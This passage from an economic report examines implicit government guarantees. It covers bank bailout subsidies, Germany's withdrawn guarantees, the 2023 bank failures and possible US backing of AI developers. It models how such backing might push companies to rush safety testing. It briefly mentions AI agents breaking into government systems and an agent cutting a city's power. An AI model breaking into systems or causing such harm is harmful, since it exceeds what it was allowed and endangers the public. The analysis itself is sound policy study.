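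In the same model, the average chance of a rescue is still about 87 percent. But if the chance of no rescue rises from 5 to 13 percent, a lender's expected loss in a default becomes 2.6 times as large. Large banks therefore lost much of their subsidy even though creditors still thought a rescue was by far the most likely outcome.

Falasconi (2025), in *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads*, used a different method and also found that expectations of bailouts had fallen. After 2010 the average extra interest that large US banks paid on unsecured debt was 0.34 percentage points higher than before the crisis, although option prices implied that their risk of default had gone back down. In Falasconi's model, lower expectations of a bailout account for 0.28 points of the rise. Riskier business conditions added about 0.18 points, and tougher capital rules subtracted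 about 0.12. On $100 billion of debt, 0.28 points comes to $280 million a year. Schäfer's study of market reactions to reforms in several countries also found lower expectations of bailouts, with the strongest effects for Dodd-Frank.

The estimates differ partly because GAO compared large banks with small ones, while Berndt and colleagues compared large banks with their own past. The newer method also depends on a guess about what lenders would lose without a rescue. In the example above, if that loss is 25 percent instead of 50, a charge of 0.2 points implies a 60 percent chance of a rescue instead of 80. The subsidy probably fell after 2010, but nobody can say precisely how large it was or is.

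### What happened when Germany withdrew a guarantee

If implicit guarantees encourage banks to take risks, removing one should make them more careful. This is hard to test in America because nobody knows exactly when creditors change their minds about whether the government would rescue a bank. German state and local governments, however, explicitly guaranteed the debts of publicly owned banks. European competition officials objected, and in July 2001 the two sides agreed to end the guarantee.

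*The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2010) matched the accounts of Germany's savings banks, which lend to local households and small firms, with those of their business borrowers from 1996 to 2006. After 2001 the savings banks dropped their riskiest borrowers and made smaller loans. The average borrower's Z-score, which is higher for companies less likely to go bankrupt, rose by 7.5 percent. The remaining borrowers paid 0.46 percentage points more interest even though they were safer. Banks that had been riskier to begin with changed the most, and German banks that had never had the guarantee did not change in this way.

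By contrast, Fischer, Hainz and colleagues (2014), in *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives*, found that Germany's larger regional banks, the Landesbanken, lent to riskier companies after 2001 than other banks did, and charged them less. The change was greatest at the Landesbanken that expected the largest drop in their credit ratings.

The terms of the agreement help explain this, because they let the banks issue guaranteed bonds until July 2005, as long as the bonds matured by the end of 2015. The Landesbanken knew that their future profits would shrink, which made their charters less valuable to them, but their lenders still had no reason to monitor their risks. The banks borrowed heavily before the deadline and put some of the money into vehicles that bought mortgage securities. Seven Landesbanken came to sponsor about 7 percent of the world market in the short-term debt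 that funded such vehicles.

The evidence on the savings banks is less settled than it first looks. Körner and Schnabel (2013), in *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline*, concluded that the savings banks took more risk after the change. They argued that funding costs rose because the Landesbanken passed on their own higher costs, not because creditors watched the savings banks more closely. Savings banks relied mostly on deposits that a separate scheme protected, so it is harder to explain why creditors would suddenly have disciplined them. The Landesbank result is easier to interpret and is a good argument against announcing the end of a guarantee years before it takes effect.

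### March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank had $209 billion of assets at the end of 2022, and about 94 percent of its deposits were above the insurance limit. Many of these deposits belonged to technology companies that had the same investors. Marketplace's *The history of too big to fail* (2023) compares the bank to Continental, which also depended on a concentrated group of large depositors.

Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Its unrealized losses on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were almost as large as its capital, but the rules let it leave those losses out of its capital calculations. It therefore counted as well capitalized, and the triggers of the 1991 act did not apply. The thrifts had the same problem in 1981, but Silicon Valley Bank's depositors could withdraw their money within hours. On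 March 9, 2023, they withdrew $42 billion, and by the next morning, when regulators closed the bank, they had asked for about $100 billion more.

Two days later New York closed Signature Bank, which also had mostly uninsured deposits. Federal officials invoked the systemic risk exception for both banks and repaid every depositor in full. Shareholders and bondholders got no protection. The FDIC estimated that covering the uninsured deposits would cost about $16 billion and charged it to 114 larger banks over the next two years.

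Officials had a case for doing this, because depositors were already leaving other midsize banks and thousands of companies could have missed their payrolls. But the ten largest accounts at Silicon Valley Bank together held $13.3 billion, so much of the protection went to customers with the means to check the bank's safety. Conover had spoken only of the country's 11 largest banks. Neither of these two ranked that high in 2023, so after that weekend large depositors had reason to think that the guarantee also covered smaller banks.

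Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen told a Senate committee that week that uninsured depositors would get this treatment only if officials found a risk to the whole system. Her position was much like Conover's, since a small bank's failure would almost never meet that test. The FDIC can still protect all depositors at a smaller bank when a buyer makes that the cheapest option, as it did at United Fidelity in November 2026. Large depositors in LaGrange, Georgia, did not get that protection in May of that year.

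### Whether to insure more deposits

In May 2023 the FDIC set out three options for deposit insurance: raising the limit modestly, insuring all deposits, or insuring business payment accounts up to a much higher limit than other accounts. It favoured the third. In September 2025 Senators Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Angela Alsobrooks, a Democrat, proposed insuring accounts that pay no interest up to $10 million, except at the largest banks.

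Supporters say that a company needs cash for wages and suppliers and cannot realistically audit its bank. A firm with $2 million in its payroll account would need eight banks to stay under the present limit, though some banks use networks that spread the money across several banks for it. Supporters also argue that the limit favours the largest banks. If investors and depositors believe those banks are fully protected anyway, a nervous company will move its money there from a smaller bank.

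The main objection is that wider deposit insurance would weaken market discipline. Calomiris and Jaremski add that a run on a solvent bank isn't necessarily a panic, since depositors have good reason to withdraw their money before a bank becomes insolvent. In 2017 they also warned Congress against judging the cost of wider coverage by calm years, because of what the wartime boom had done to the state insurance schemes.

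How much would be lost depends on how closely these depositors watch their banks now. At both Continental and Silicon Valley Bank, they financed years of rapid growth and then left all at once, which suggests they were not watching closely. Limiting the extra coverage to accounts that pay no interest would also remove one danger, since weak thrifts attracted insured money in the 1980s by offering high rates. A bank could still compete for these accounts in other ways, such as by offering generous loans to the same companies.

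Higher coverage would require higher premiums or leave the insurance fund smaller relative to the deposits it covers. Banks with few large business customers would help pay for a benefit that mostly went to other banks. The general limit was still $250,000 when United Fidelity failed in November 2026.

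## What backing AI companies have from the US government

No AI company has a promise like the one Congress made to bank depositors in 1933. The federal government helps the industry in many ways, but none of its current help commits it to repay an AI company's lenders. The ideas closest to such a commitment have only been discussed, and the people who raised some of them have withdrawn them.

| Form of backing | Position in early December 2026 | Would it repay lenders to a failed AI company? |
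|---|---|---|
| Tax breaks, federal land and government contracts | In force | No |
| $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear plant that will power Microsoft's data centres | Made in November 2025 | No |
| Government shares in 40 companies, including chip and minerals firms | In force | No |
| Government shares in AI developers | Under discussion, with no public agreement | Not by law |
| Federal guarantee of data-centre debt | OpenAI's finance chief raised the idea in November 2025 and withdrew it | Yes |
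| Rescue of a failing developer | Officials ruled it out in November 2025 | Probably, depending on the terms |

### Help the companies already get

Most of the existing help makes it cheaper or quicker to build and power data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. *AI and the American Dream*, Myers West's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026, lists the nuclear loan, $1 billion of AI funding in the 2025 budget act, federal land for data centres and partnerships with national laboratories. Myers West co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. The institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* also lists tax credits, faster adoption of AI by government agencies and help with selling American AI abroad.

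Most of this support is better described as a subsidy, though the institute calls it a bailout that has already begun. The institute defines a bailout as support that prevents a collapse, and the AI companies were growing fast and raising private money easily. The nuclear loan, for example, went to the plant's owner, Constellation, so taxpayers mainly bear the risk that the plant can't sell its power.

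*How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) uses a distinction that the law professor Cheryl Block drew after the savings and loan crisis. Overt bailouts provide cash or credit guarantees, while covert ones work through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competitors. The accounting rules that kept insolvent thrifts open in the 1980s would count as a covert bailout.

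They class several measures from 2026 as covert. In the summer the Securities and Exchange Commission exempted some data-centre bonds from important rules on packaging debt into securities. On November 12 the White House urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. That month the Senate also passed a large permitting bill that would make data centres easier to build, and the bill then went to the House.

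A quicker permit doesn't help a company that can't pay its debts, so the bill looks more like another subsidy. The bond exemption matters more here because it makes data-centre debt easier to sell to a wide range of investors. The more people hold the debt, the more will ask for help if it isn't repaid.

### Government shareholdings

The government has also been buying shares in companies it considers strategic. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts 40 such companies, in industries including chips, critical minerals, quantum computing and nuclear energy. The first was the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government became its largest shareholder by buying 9.9 percent for $8.9 billion. Much of that money came from grants the government had already promised Intel. Klaassen argues that the government buys these shares to gain control rather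 than to rescue the companies.

In June 2026 President Trump said the government might take shares in AI developers too. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the companies he had in mind included OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Elon Musk's xAI. Senator Bernie Sanders had made a similar case a few days earlier. Trump presented the idea as a way to make the American people rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*) rather than to keep the companies alive.

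Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, summarizes a Financial Times report that OpenAI executives had suggested giving the government 5 percent of the company. That stake would be worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion. Other developers might also have to hand over 5 percent, which would be worth about $48 billion in Anthropic's case. The talks were at an early stage, and the plan might need an act of Congress.

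In July 2026, PYMNTS reported that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in the company (*Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*). Trump ruled out nationalizing the AI companies in an interview published on October 1, but when asked about taking shares in them, he answered "I might" (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). By early December, no agreement on a stake in any AI developer had become public.

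If OpenAI gave the government shares, the stake would matter to lenders because letting a $42.6 billion public holding become worthless would be politically embarrassing. Fannie Mae's lenders relied on that company's ties to the government in much the same way. The gift would bring OpenAI no cash to help pay its debts. It would not protect lenders by law either, since the government, like any shareholder, would normally lose its stake before they lost anything.

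### The "backstop" of November 2025

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal event that she expected a federal "backstop" to help finance the company's data centres. The same day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that AI's economic impact would be so large that "the government ends up as the insurer of last resort", Gizmodo reported.

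Friar withdrew the remark within hours. She wrote that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point" and that OpenAI was not seeking one for its infrastructure commitments (*Sam Altman says he doesn’t want the government to bail out OpenAI*). The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions (Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025)).

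Altman's two statements can both be true, because a government can end up paying for an industry's losses even if nobody asked it to promise that it would.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, responded that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He said the country had at least five major developers and that if one failed, others would take its place. Other officials said the administration was not considering a backstop and had no plans to (Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025)).

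A few weeks later Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half of the country's economic growth and that a reversal "would risk recession". *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, by the Open Markets Institute, quotes the remark. The institute thinks people who say such things expect to need a rescue, but people also commonly say them to argue for helping an industry grow. The remark does show that a senior official who had ruled out a bailout believed an AI crash would do serious economic damage.

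### Who would lose money

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $131 billion on data centres in the first quarter of 2026, 71 percent more than a year earlier, according to Myers West. In the spring they expected to spend about $700 billion over the whole year. By the autumn, the plans listed in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (Fortune, October 2026) added up to as much as $740 billion.

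A growing share of the money is borrowed. Morgan Stanley expects large technology companies to spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 and to generate only half of that in cash. Big technology firms issued $121 billion of new debt in 2025, and Morgan Stanley forecast in June that AI-related debt worldwide would top $500 billion in 2026. The two debt figures cover different groups of borrowers, so comparing them overstates the growth.

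Much of this construction is for OpenAI. Its contracts include $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft, $38 billion with Amazon and $22 billion with CoreWeave, which rents out data centres. With its chip deals, the total passes $1 trillion, more than the company is worth. Some suppliers also own part of OpenAI. Microsoft has about a quarter, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced a $100 billion investment. If OpenAI failed, such a supplier would lose both future sales and the value of its OpenAI shares.

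The contract totals are much larger than the losses would be if a developer failed, because most of the buildings don't exist yet. Suppose a supplier signs a $100 billion contract with a developer and has so far built $20 billion of data centres through a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company whose debts don't appear on the supplier's own books. The vehicle borrowed $15 billion, and its owners put in $5 billion. If the developer then fails, the vehicle has to find other customers.

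| What new customers will pay | Value of the data centres | Loss to the owners | Loss to the lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same rent | $20 billion | 0 | 0 |
| 60% of the old rent | $12 billion | $5 billion | $3 billion |
| 30% of the old rent | $6 billion | $5 billion | $9 billion |

The supplier never receives the $100 billion, but it doesn't have to build the rest of the data centres either. The lenders' loss depends on how much anybody else wants the computers. It could be close to zero if one developer fails while its rivals are short of capacity, or most of the loan if demand for AI falls everywhere.

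Those lenders include many institutions that ordinary savers depend on. Private credit funds, which lend money outside the banking system, supply a growing share of data-centre debt, and they raise much of their money from life insurers, pension plans and retirement accounts. New York's and Pennsylvania's state pension plans, for example, have invested in a $7 billion fund that helped finance a data centre for Meta in Louisiana. Banks also lend to private credit funds, and Myers West warns that regulators and investors can't easily see how much they lend.

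Shareholders could lose far more than lenders. About 60 percent of Americans own shares, and seven technology companies make up roughly a third of the market's value. Myers West cites an estimate that households could lose over $20 trillion of wealth in an AI crash, about $3 trillion more than in the financial crisis. She also cites a calculation that a $1 trillion fall in share prices would cut consumer spending by about $35 billion. At the same rate, a $20 trillion fall would cut it by about $700 billion. This is a guess about a crash across the whole market, which the failure of one developer would not necessarily cause.

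If an AI company failed, government agencies that use its models would have to switch to another developer's, unless the company kept operating in bankruptcy. Switching would be easier if Sacks is right that the remaining developers could take over.

### The case for expecting a rescue

Leicht's late 2025 essay *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* explains well why people might expect the government to save OpenAI, although Leicht doubts that it would. A collapse could end a stock market boom that the president takes credit for. OpenAI's contracts have also given powerful companies and foreign governments a reason to lobby for its survival. And Washington wants American companies to stay ahead in a technology it regards as strategically vital.

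Sacks would reply that the country needs AI but not OpenAI. Leicht doubts that officials could separate the two in practice, because OpenAI's collapse would hurt the suppliers and scare off the investors that its rivals also need. OpenAI's valuation has risen from $500 billion to $852 billion since the essay appeared.

Leicht also thinks OpenAI gains more from looking too big to fail than it would from an actual bailout. The impression discourages politicians from withdrawing their support, and it reassures investors, since lenders accept a lower return when they expect a rescue. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, went further in a November 2025 letter, suggesting that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that officials would have to step in. But a company that simply expected to grow very fast would also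 sign large contracts with many partners, so the contracts alone don't show what OpenAI intended.

### The case against

Leicht gives several reasons to think a bailout unlikely. The government rescued carmakers in 2008–09 because they employed many people in a politically important state, and it rescued the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971 because the military needed it. OpenAI has few employees, most of them in California, which is not a swing state. It would have to argue that the military needs it as it needed Lockheed, and a crash would weaken that argument by suggesting that AI was less valuable than its supporters had claimed.

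That last point holds only if demand for AI is disappointing. A developer with valuable technology could also fail because it promised to buy more computing power than it could afford. Officials might then be keen to save the technology, but they could let the company go through bankruptcy, in which a court can reduce its debts while it keeps operating.

Leicht also argues that other companies could use the chips, buildings and staff, so a collapse would destroy less than the closure of a car industry would. This is persuasive if only one developer fails. If all of them are in trouble, the most likely buyers will also be short of money, and the data centres could sit empty, as office towers in Dallas did in the 1980s.

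The public's dislike of AI is another obstacle. Stan mentions polling in which 71 percent of Americans opposed building data centres. Opposition to a bailout also grew during 2026:

- Senator Warren's office published a letter in January that pressed Altman on when OpenAI would ask for a bailout (Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026)).
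- Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters proposed a House resolution against bailouts in October. Luckey (2026), in *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*, reports that it covers banks and other lenders ruined by AI investments as well as AI companies, and calls for help to go to households instead.
- Campaigners asked lawmakers to rule out a rescue in November, as Nvidia's share price fell (Common Dreams' *‘Not One Dollar’* (2026)).
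- Senator Adam Schiff planned a similar resolution in the Senate, according to Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026).

Casar wants a vote early in the new Congress, in which Democrats will have the majority. But the House resolution is not binding and would leave existing laws on federal assistance in place. The government rescued banks in 2008 even though the rescues were unpopular. According to Quartz, the anger still haunted politicians 17 years later, which might make the next Congress more reluctant to approve a rescue.

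The government has also shown it is willing to act against these companies. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on an Anthropic model, then lifted them at the start of July. In his October interview, Trump threatened penalties for companies whose AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into government systems. Neither rules out a rescue, since regulators also restricted and fined banks that the government later saved.

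The government looks unlikely to rescue a single developer that fails on its own, because the developer has rivals, its models could keep running through bankruptcy, and voters would object. In a general crash, however, officials would face falling share prices, troubled lenders and a possible recession all at once, and they already have legal powers to help banks. The first government money might therefore go to the AI companies' lenders, while the developers went bankrupt.

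### What market prices could reveal

Investors' trades are a better guide to their expectations than politicians' statements. Myers West reports that more investors are buying credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, to protect their AI investments. An investor who was sure of a rescue would have little reason to pay for this protection. The purchases suggest some doubt about a rescue, but they don't show how much, since an investor who thought a rescue 80 percent likely might still insure against the other 20 percent.

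A low interest rate on AI debt would not prove that lenders expect a rescue. Companies like Amazon and Microsoft do much of the borrowing, and they could borrow at low rates anyway because they have large profits from other businesses. The method that Berndt and colleagues used to estimate the chance of a bank rescue requires publicly traded shares, so it could not yet be applied to OpenAI, which was still preparing to sell shares to the public in July 2026. Credit ratings could also help show whether a rescue is expected if agencies assumed government support for AI companies, as they did for large banks.

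The events of November 2025 could provide another test like the one O'Hara and Shaw ran on bank shares in 1984. Friar's remark made a guarantee look more likely, and the White House's denial within two days made it look less likely. If lenders had taken the idea seriously, the cost of insuring the debt of OpenAI's main suppliers should have fallen after the remark and risen after the denial. Other AI news moved the same prices that week, so only a large change would be convincing.

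## What government backing could do to the risks AI companies take

A deposit guarantee covers only the money that savers have lent to a bank. An AI company can similarly lose its investors' money, but its systems can also harm people who never dealt with it, for example if an AI agent cuts off a city's power. Government backing could change how the company treats either risk, depending on whether the government promises to repay the company's lenders, limit what the company owes after an accident, or keep it in business by buying its services or shares.

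| Backing | Risk | Who bears the loss now | Who would bear it with backing | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaying lenders | Investors' money | Owners, then lenders | Owners, then taxpayers | Cheaper debt, more building |
| Repaying lenders | Harm to others | The company up to what it owns, then the victims | The same, but lenders no longer lose if claims bankrupt the company | Lenders stop asking about safety |
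| Limited liability for accidents | Investors' money | Owners, then lenders | The same, but accident claims take less from them | Cheaper funding of every kind |
| Limited liability for accidents | Harm to others | The company up to what it owns, then the victims | The company up to the limit, then victims or taxpayers | Less care, if the company could have paid more than the limit |
| Contracts or government shares | Investors' money | Owners, then lenders | Partly taxpayers | More caution or less, depending on what would end the support |
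| Contracts or government shares | Harm to others | The company up to what it owns, then the victims | The same, with taxpayers helping the company to pay | The same, and officials may be slower to punish |

Nobody has yet observed an AI developer with guarantees like these. The last column is therefore inference from economic theory and from other industries.

### Cheaper debt and faster building

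Weak thrifts used insured deposits to grow quickly in the 1980s. AI companies have no insured depositors, so a government promise to repay their lenders would mainly make their debt cheaper. They could then build more data centres sooner, including some not worth building.

Suppose a data centre costs 100 and the company borrows all of it. The data centre has a 90 percent chance of bringing in 108 within a year and a 10 percent chance of bringing in nothing, so on average it brings in 97.2, which is 2.8 less than it cost.

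| Chance that the government repays the lenders | Repayment that lenders demand | Owners' expected profit | Taxpayers' expected loss | Does the company build it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111.1 | None | 0 | No |
| 50% | 105.3 | 2.5 | 5.3 | Yes |

Without a guarantee, lenders demand more in repayment than the data centre could ever earn, but a 50% chance of a rescue lets the owners make money on a project that wastes 2.8. The effect would probably be small for Amazon or Microsoft, which can already borrow cheaply, and larger for OpenAI and the specialist firms that rent out data centres.

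Life insurance policyholders may be the closest thing AI finance has to insured depositors. Dayen (2026), in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble*, points out that private credit firms own many AI-related assets, and that many of their parent companies also own life insurers, which can end up holding the bad loans. If a life insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders, up to limits set by each state. Policyholders therefore have little reason to check whether their insurer is lending to data centres. This guarantee already exists and needs no federal decision. But it protects policyholders rather than AI companies, and state regulators restrict what insurers may invest in.

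Protecting lenders could also weaken safety a little. Lenders that could lose money if a developer is sued have a reason to ask how it tests its systems, and protection would remove that reason. But most lenders are probably poor judges of AI safety, so losing their scrutiny may not matter much.

### When expected survival makes owners careful

Government backing that helps an AI company survive raises the value of its future profits. This could make its owners careful, as a valuable charter makes a bank's owners careful, but the backing could also remove the penalty for recklessness. The effect depends on whether the owners would still lose the company after an accident they caused.

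Suppose a developer can either finish testing a new model or release it early. Finishing the tests gives it a 60 percent chance of surviving the competition. Releasing early raises that chance to 80 percent but adds a 10 percent chance of an accident that ruins the company, so its overall chance of survival is 72 percent (0.8 × 0.9). Now suppose the government would rescue the company in three out of four cases of failure.

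| | Chance of survival if it finishes testing | Chance of survival if it releases early | Better for the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backing | 60% | 72% | Release early |
| Backing after a commercial failure only | 90% | 86% | Finish testing |
| Backing after an accident as well | 90% | 93% | Release early |

When the government covers only commercial failure, owners worry less about falling behind a rival and more about accidents, so they have less reason to release early. Covering accidents too leads them to release early again. This assumes that owners keep their shares in a rescue. If the government saved the company but wiped out its shareholders, as it nearly wiped out Continental Illinois's, their incentives would be the same as with no backing.

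Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric with a similar result. A company that mainly fears being ruined by lawsuits may spend more on safety than the harm justifies. If it mainly fears being ruined by low profits, it spends too little, because every dollar spent on safety brings it closer to failure. Trout thinks most AI start-ups are more afraid of falling behind than of being sued.

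Some evidence from other industries suggests that financial pressure reduces safety. Trout cites studies, including one of airlines, in which companies with low operating margins had less safe products or more injuries at work. These companies may have had too little money for safety, so the studies don't show that fear of failure was the cause. For AI, Trout relies on press reports that leading developers rushed their tests for dangerous abilities or ran them only after releasing a model. The developers had no federal guarantee at the time, so competition was apparently enough to make them take risks, as it was for the bankers near the 6,000 line.

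### Desperate companies and reluctant officials

The owners of an AI company that is about to fail, like those of an insolvent thrift, have little left to lose. Suppose a developer has assets worth 90 and debts of 100. If it spends another year on testing, it will run out of cash and its owners will get nothing. If it releases the system now, there is a 20 percent chance that the company will be worth 150, leaving 50 for the owners after debts, and a 10 percent chance that the system will cause harm of 500. On average, releasing the system now gains the owners 10 and causes harm of 50.

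Much of the damage from an AI developer's failed bet would fall on people with no connection to the company, whereas the damage from a thrift's fell mostly on its insurer. Protecting the developer's lenders could make this worse, because they might keep lending when they would otherwise have cut it off. Money to finish the tests, or a quick bankruptcy under new managers, would remove the developer's reason to take the bet. The danger would come in a downturn, since the leading developers could still raise plenty of money in 2026.

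Government ownership raises a different problem. If OpenAI gave the government 5 percent of its shares, a safety rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the government about $4.3 billion. That is small relative to the federal budget, but the loss would be awkward for the officials who had announced the stake. Thrift regulators put off closures partly because closing a thrift meant admitting a loss, and officials might put off enforcing AI safety rules for a similar reason. The comparison is limited, because the government didn't own the thrifts. Owning shares would also give the government a reason to enforce the rules, since it would lose money if an accident wrecked the company.

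Contracts could have the same effect if agencies came to depend on one company's models. The Fulcrum's opinion piece *Is AI too big to fail?* suggests requiring public services to be able to run without AI in an emergency. Officials could then suspend a dangerous system, or let its maker fail, without stopping the service.

### A company worth 10 that could do 100 of harm

Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and one of its systems could do $100 billion of harm. A court could order the company to pay the full $100 billion, but its owners can lose only $10 billion. Even without government backing, they can ignore nine-tenths of the harm. Such a company is called judgment-proof, because a court cannot collect money the company doesn't have.

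*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes how limits on what owners can lose affect safety. Suppose an accident that would cause 100 of harm has a 10 percent chance of happening, and tests costing 3 would cut the chance to 2 percent. The tests would prevent 8 of harm on average, so they are well worth doing. Whether the owners pay for them depends on how much they could lose.

| Company's worth | Legal limit on liability | Most the owners could lose | What the tests save them, on average | Do they pay 3 for the tests? |
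|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 10 | 0.8 | No |
| 10 | 50 | 10 | 0.8 | No |
| 200 | None | 100 | 8 | Yes |
| 200 | 50 | 50 | 4 | Yes |
| 200 | 20 | 20 | 1.6 | No |

A liability limit of 50 changes nothing for the small company, which could never have paid that much, but a limit of 20 stops the large company from testing. The limit therefore matters most for companies that could have paid. Debt also matters, because if the large company borrows 190 against its data centres, the lenders normally get paid before accident victims, and the owners have only 10 left to lose.

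In the table, a company pays for every accident it causes. Under that rule, a company worth 35 would skip the tests, because they cost 3 and reduce its expected loss by only 2.8. If a company had to pay only when it was careless, it would have a stronger incentive to test, because testing would free it from liability altogether. The company worth 35 would then pay 3 for the tests to avoid an expected loss of 3.5. The company worth 10 would skip them under both rules.

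Shavell also showed why such companies rarely buy enough insurance. If somebody with $30,000 buys $100,000 of liability cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims. The government can make insurance compulsory, but the effect on safety depends on whether the insurer can check what the company does. In the example, full cover costs 10 without the tests and 2 with them. If the insurer can check whether the company ran the tests, the lower premium gives the company a reason to run them. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way and the company no longer risks even its own 10, so it may take less care than it did without insurance.

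Another remedy is to let only companies with enough assets do the risky work. But Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that this can shut out small companies whose work would have been worth the risk.

There is good evidence for the judgment-proof problem in other industries. Trout's 2025 article cites two studies of environmental damage that found it. One of them, Judson Boomhower's study of oil and gas drilling, also found that compulsory insurance improved results.

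Whether AI companies are judgment-proof depends on the size of the accident. Trout considered a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most coverage any company can buy from commercial insurers. In mid-2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could clearly have paid it, but it might have bankrupted many start-ups, possibly including OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic have since become far more valuable, and both could now probably raise $20 billion in normal times. But their valuations aren't cash and could collapse after the accident that produced the bill.

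The worst case is also larger than $20 billion. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) think an AI catastrophe that does about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers then stopped covering AI and businesses stopped using it.

### What nuclear power's liability cap did

In the 1950s American utilities were reluctant to build nuclear plants that could bankrupt them, and insurers would not cover the worst accidents. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped the industry's liability. The act now divides the cost of an accident into layers:

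- Private insurance, which each operator has to carry, pays roughly the first $500 million.
- All the country's reactor operators together pay roughly the next $13 billion.
- The government is the backstop above that, though the act sets no money aside and leaves Congress to decide on further compensation.

At first the government agreed to cover operators above their private insurance for a fee, which it set by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate. Trout (2024) points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that an operator could lower this fee only by designing a smaller plant. Better training or maintenance didn't reduce it, so the fee had the same flaw as a flat premium for deposit insurance.

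Congress later gradually replaced this federal cover with the industry's shared layer. That layer comes to roughly $140 million for each of the country's about 95 reactors, and the operator that caused the accident owes no more than the others. Operators therefore have a reason to watch one another, but they did little of this until 1979. They would have to pay only after a large accident, and none had yet happened.

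In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Its operator had private liability insurance, and Trout's 2025 article finds that the insurer made real efforts to monitor the plants it covered. The accident turned the public and regulators against the whole industry. Operators then set up a mutual insurer, owned by its members, and an institute to inspect every plant. The mutual covers only plants that belong to the institute, and the inspections now affect their premiums. The institute once leaked damaging information about one owner to the federal regulator, and the leak led to the removal of the company's top managers.

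None of this shows whether the cap made operators less careful. Every commercial plant was under it, so there are no uncapped plants to compare them with. Serious accidents are too rare to reveal a pattern, and strict federal licensing applied throughout. Safety improved a great deal after 1979 with the cap still in place, so a cap evidently doesn't rule out high standards when inspectors and other companies insist on them.

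Terrorism insurance provides slightly better evidence of moral hazard. After September 11, 2001, Congress agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from terrorism and charged them nothing in advance. Trout cites research that compared this program with similar ones in other rich countries and found moral hazard among the US insurers. But the research is about how insurers behaved, not whether anyone took less care to prevent an attack.

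A nuclear operator also risks losing its own reactor in an accident, which gives it a strong reason for care that an AI company may lack. The accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor that had been in commercial service for only about three months. An AI system could do great harm without damaging its maker's models or data centres.

### Insurance schemes for AI

Ordinary business insurance probably covers most of the small accidents that AI causes today. It is less likely to cover the largest ones in full, because policies nearly always exclude acts of war, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit what the insurer pays on any one claim.

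Trout and colleagues propose layered coverage like that in the Price-Anderson Act. Private companies would cover the first losses, partly through a mutual insurer owned by the AI developers, and the government would cover the excess. The lead author works for a company that insures AI and so has an interest in the idea. The other authors include people from insurers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic, and not all of them endorse every claim.

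Trout's 2025 article goes further and would make this insurance compulsory for a few major developers, though only for catastrophes that harm people other than their customers. Ideally, a single mutual insurer would cover all of these developers. A developer could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through a company it owned.

If a small group of AI companies shared losses and policed one another, the arrangement would look more like Indiana's bank guarantee of 1834 than like the FDIC. The companies would need an exemption from competition law, because they are fierce rivals. Like the Kansas fund, whose banks all depended on the harvest, the arrangement could also face many claims at once. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of AI deployments. If one of those models had a serious flaw, thousands of customers could make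 claims.

The scheme would also have to meet Shavell's condition that insurers can see how careful a company is. Insurers don't seem very good at judging this yet. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. But in a separate survey, only one business in five said it had a mature system for overseeing AI agents. Records of past claims are little help when the technology changes within months, so Trout and colleagues want insurers to test AI systems themselves, and expect cover in the billions of dollars to be possible by 2030 if the industry cooperates on data and standards.

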